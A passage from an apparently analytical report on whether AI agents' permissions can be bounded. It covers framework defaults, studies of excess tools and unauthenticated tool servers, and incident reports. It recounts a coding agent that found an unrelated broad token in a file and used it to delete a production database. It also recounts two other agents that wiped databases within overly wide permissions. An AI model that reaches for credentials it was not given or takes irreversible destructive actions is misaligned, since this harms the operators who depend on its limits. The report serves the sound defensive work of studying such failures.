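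Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text of that duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for an audit. If a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a full year and the operator deletes each log after six months, an auditor who arrives in January will have no logs from March.

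## Deployed agents: surveys of permissions and reports of incidents

A complete set of records can settle a claim about one operator's agent, but operators rarely publish them. Outsiders therefore have to learn how people restrict agents in practice from public software and settings, and from incidents that someone chose to report.

### What agent frameworks restrict by default

*Delegation Without Trust* checks three agent frameworks and MCP's authorisation rules against eight requirements for systems in which agents pass work to each other. Its two authors work at VotalAI, which sells a gateway for agents. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then asked what each product provides without extra work by the developer. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 specification.

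| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| A person's grant lies behind every permission, and anyone can trace it | No | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No | No |
| Tokens work only for their holder | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire soon | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
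| A complete, tamper-evident log exists | No | No |
| Software outside the model makes access decisions | No | Partly |

The three frameworks met none of the requirements, so a developer who adds no safeguards gets no protection from the framework. Agents built with these frameworks can still have firm limits, because the developer chooses which credentials to give the agent.

The ratings for MCP depend more on judgment. A second table in the same paper rates nine standards, and it differs from the first on how fully MCP covers key changes, revocation and logging. In the second table, only macaroons and Biscuit fully support narrowing permissions at each delegation.

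The researchers also built a broker that meets the requirements. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent behind the broker could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on its own token instead, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100, because the set-up gave that token access to every action. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but the cryptography is a better reason than this test to expect that result, since random forgeries would almost never match a valid signature. The simulations used no live model, and the code isn't public.

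According to the paper, the broker blocks confused deputies, but it can only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. An attack like the one on the GitHub user would still work if the task's grant covered both the public and private repositories.

### Unneeded tools in 1,187 configurations

An agent's configuration usually describes its job and lists its tools, so researchers can look for unneeded tools without running the agent. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,187 configurations from six sources and labelled each tool as needed or excess. Overall, 43% of the tools were excess.

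That isn't an estimate for deployed agents, because two of the data sets were deliberately built with excess tools. For a third source, the coding agent SWE-agent, the researchers counted a tool as excess if the agent didn't use it in one recorded run, but it might need that tool in the next.

Three sources are closer to a survey: CrewAI agents from public code repositories, templates for the automation product n8n, and the tool lists of live MCP servers. The researchers counted a tool in these sources as excess only if two language models both labeled it unnecessary. Two thirds of the 661 configurations had no excess tools, and a single MCP server accounted for 337 of the 1,457 excess tools in its group. The two models' labels matched only moderately for CrewAI and n8n, so the shares for those sources are rough.

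The researchers then tested how well a scanner could find the excess tools. The scanner combined five keyword rules, which mostly compare the words in the job description with each tool's name and permissions. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tools that are really excess) with recall (the share of excess tools that the scanner flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

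A scanner that flagged every tool would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.60, so a useful scanner needs an F1 above 0.60.

| Source | Configurations | Excess tools | F1, flag every tool | F1, keyword rules | F1, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 298 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| n8n | 219 | 8% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| MCP servers | 144 | 49% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
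| InjecAgent | 340 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SWE-agent | 130 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Synthetic | 56 | 62% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| All | 1,187 | 43% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

On the MCP servers and SWE-agent, the keyword rules did no better than flagging everything. Their excellent score on InjecAgent means little, because the needed tool always comes first in those configurations, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets a perfect score without reading any names. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data. A vendor could easily quote the InjecAgent score alone, so Zhao, who also led the work on *CatchBench*, recommends comparing any such scanner with a trivial baseline on every data source.

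Even a good scanner would provide limited evidence for a claim about every input. Across all sources, the rules missed 9% of the excess tools, and about half of the tools they flagged were needed. A list of tools also doesn't show what the credential behind each tool permits. A database tool that a support agent needs doesn't count as excess, even when it connects through a role that can read every customer's data.

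### Tool servers and cloud permissions

Independent studies of tool servers mostly measure whether a server checks who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had meant to keep internal gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

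*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 92% of 414 audited MCP servers lacked OAuth. That figure is higher partly because of the sample. It also includes servers protected by a fixed token, although some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. In a larger pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands and required no authentication.

A narrow credential does not protect data on a server that requires no credential. If the help desk's developers had left an open MCP server connected to the ticket database, the support agent could read company B's tickets through that server without using its token. This would violate the condition that every request passes the enforcement point.

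Neither study measured how much a token permits once a server accepts it. *SkillScope* (2026) comes closer. It examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages that teach an agent a task and may include code. It confirmed actions beyond what the task needed in 6,590 of them (9.6%). An action can exceed the task without being forbidden, so the 9.6% isn't the share of skills that would violate an operator's F.

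Studies of ordinary software suggest that broad permissions were common before agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured serverless applications, whose code a cloud platform runs on demand. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the analysis found that the applications needed only 1,896. Wildcards inflate the total, since one asterisk can stand for hundreds of permissions, but the median application still had nine permissions and needed one.

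*OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications that connect to Google accounts. Most asked for permission to read and write a whole class of data, such as a user's files, when their descriptions suggested they needed only a small part of it. The researchers attribute part of the problem to Google's coarse scopes, which an agent connecting to the same services would also face.

Surveys by security vendors are weaker evidence. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but without the number of agents in use, the count doesn't show how common such damage is. Cyera also decides what counts as damage, and it benefits from a high count because it sells a product for guarding agents. VotalAI has a similar interest, but anyone can check its statements about the three frameworks against their public code.

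### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the company's cloud provider.

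The agent looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds.

Crane published this account a little over 30 hours later, while Railway was still investigating. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, followed within days. The two accounts agree on the request and on how the agent obtained the token, but differ on much else.

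| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What the token permitted | Every operation in Railway's API | Everything in the customer's account, the broadest access Railway offers |
| Narrower tokens | Railway had none | Railway offered tokens for one workspace, project or environment |
| Backups | The deletion removed them with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies elsewhere |
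| Data | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and had large gaps | Railway recovered all of it |

Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months, while Tom's Hardware reports that the company got its data back. Techzine's account matches Crane's early one, so it probably describes the situation before Railway finished restoring the data. Full recovery is more likely, although the evidence for it comes mainly from Railway.

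The disagreement about narrower tokens matters more for prevention. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but that Railway's sign-up steps for tokens didn't make it obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit where a token works. A token for managing domains in production would have to work in production, and nothing in his description suggests that it couldn't also delete a volume there. Railway also offers finer permissions through OAuth, which it designed for outside applications acting for a user. Crane therefore seems wrong that every token had the same reach, but right that PocketOS couldn't easily have created an ordinary token for domains alone.

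Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. It also delays deleting backups and plans to make clearer what each kind of token can access. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked about further protection, and a reply called for scoped keys.

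The 48-hour delay limits the damage but doesn't narrow any token's permissions. If F contains every deletion of a production volume, an agent with the same token can still take an action in F. If F contains only permanent deletions, the delay helps as long as someone notices in time and the agent cannot end the delay early.

### PocketOS and the five conditions

If PocketOS had given the agent a credential, c, that worked only in staging, and had claimed that the agent could never delete a production volume, the five conditions would have applied as follows.

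| Condition | At PocketOS |
|---|---|
| The agent can use no credential but c | False, because a working token sat in a file that the agent could read |
| Every request passes the enforcement point | True of this request, which Railway's API authenticated |
| Perm(c) and F do not overlap | True under this assumption |
| The enforcement point enforces the policy | True in the sense that the API did what the token permitted |
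| The other conditions stay true | False for as long as the token was within reach |

Let c′ be the domain token. The agent could get any request in Perm(c) ∪ Perm(c′) carried out, and the deletion was in Perm(c′). Narrowing c changes only Perm(c), so Perm(c′) would still have contained the deletion even if PocketOS had given the agent a credential that permitted nothing. A narrower c might even have led the agent to search more, since it went looking for a token after its own credentials had caused a problem.

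Several other measures would have prevented the database deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token off any machine where the agent ran commands, or blocked that machine from connecting to Railway's API. Railway could have offered a token that permitted only changes to domains. With such a token in the file, the agent could still have broken PocketOS's web addresses, but it couldn't have deleted the database.

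Abdelwahab instead directs customers to Railway's MCP server, where users choose which projects an agent may access and tokens expire quickly. He writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. This can hold only for requests made through the server, since an agent that finds an account-wide token on disk can still send `volumeDelete` straight to the API, as one did at PocketOS.

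### Two deletions with access the agent was given

In the July 2026 case, the agent didn't need to find a second credential because the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

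The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a temporary copy called a shadow database. Prisma explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had entered the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables. It then rebuilt the structure from outdated files, which left out two of the tables.

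The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page says that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the site had almost no users and was mainly a test project, so the loss did little harm.

The agent stayed within its scope, but the scope was too wide. If the developer had put the loss of live tables in F, the policy would have overlapped F from the start. A filter on dangerous-sounding commands might also have failed, because `migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison. A database role without permission to drop tables would have blocked the operation, whatever command caused it. But the agent had to repair the database structure, which may require dropping tables, so it would have been better to give it access only to a copy.

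Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announces that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. This prevents that particular mistake but doesn't change what the credential permits, so an agent with that credential could still drop a table with an ordinary database command.

Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalksClub, on the second case. He had let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. One command deleted the course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects, along with its automatic snapshots. Grigorev later restored the database with help from AWS.

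One critic replied that Claude had only destroyed what it was told to destroy. Grigorev partly blamed his decision to let the agent run Terraform's plan, apply and destroy steps. On either view, the agent stayed within its permissions, which were too broad. The command would have failed under a role that could create and update resources but not delete databases or snapshots.

Grigorev now reviews every plan, runs every destructive command himself, and no longer lets agents run commands. These precautions are sensible, but whether they rule out another deletion by an agent depends on where the cloud keys are. If an agent can still run commands on a machine that holds the keys, only its instructions prevent another deletion.

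| Case | What happened to the scope | Condition that was false |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent got around its assigned access with a token that was far too broad | The agent can use no credential but c |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Too wide, and the agent stayed within it | Perm(c) and F do not overlap |
| DataTalksClub | Too wide, and the agent stayed within it | Perm(c) and F do not overlap |

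### How much an incident report can establish

One reliable report is enough to refute a universal claim about the system involved. The PocketOS accounts are strong evidence that the agent found the token on disk and that Railway's API accepted it, because Crane and Railway had opposing interests but agree on both facts, and each admits something embarrassing. The agent's written "confession", which Crane quotes at length, is much weaker evidence, because a model generated it afterwards in answer to a question and it may not describe what led to the API request. The API's log of that request is more useful.

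Reports like these can also reveal causes that a tester might not have thought of, such as a comparison command that wipes a database. An auditor of another system can then test for each cause. For the support agent, the auditor might check whether any token on the agent's machine has a wider scope than its purpose suggests.

The reports can't show how often agents cause such losses. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no damage, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic loss than a minor one. A single event can also be counted more than once, since the AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July deletion.

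Incident reports also don't show that scoped credentials work elsewhere. When a service refuses a deletion, the agent gets an error and probably nobody writes about it, so the reports include almost none of these refusals.

Deletions are also much easier to notice than leaks. All three databases were visibly empty within minutes or hours, and their owners had strong reason to investigate. If the support agent read one of company B's tickets, the ticket would remain, and without a log of the read, both companies might never find out.
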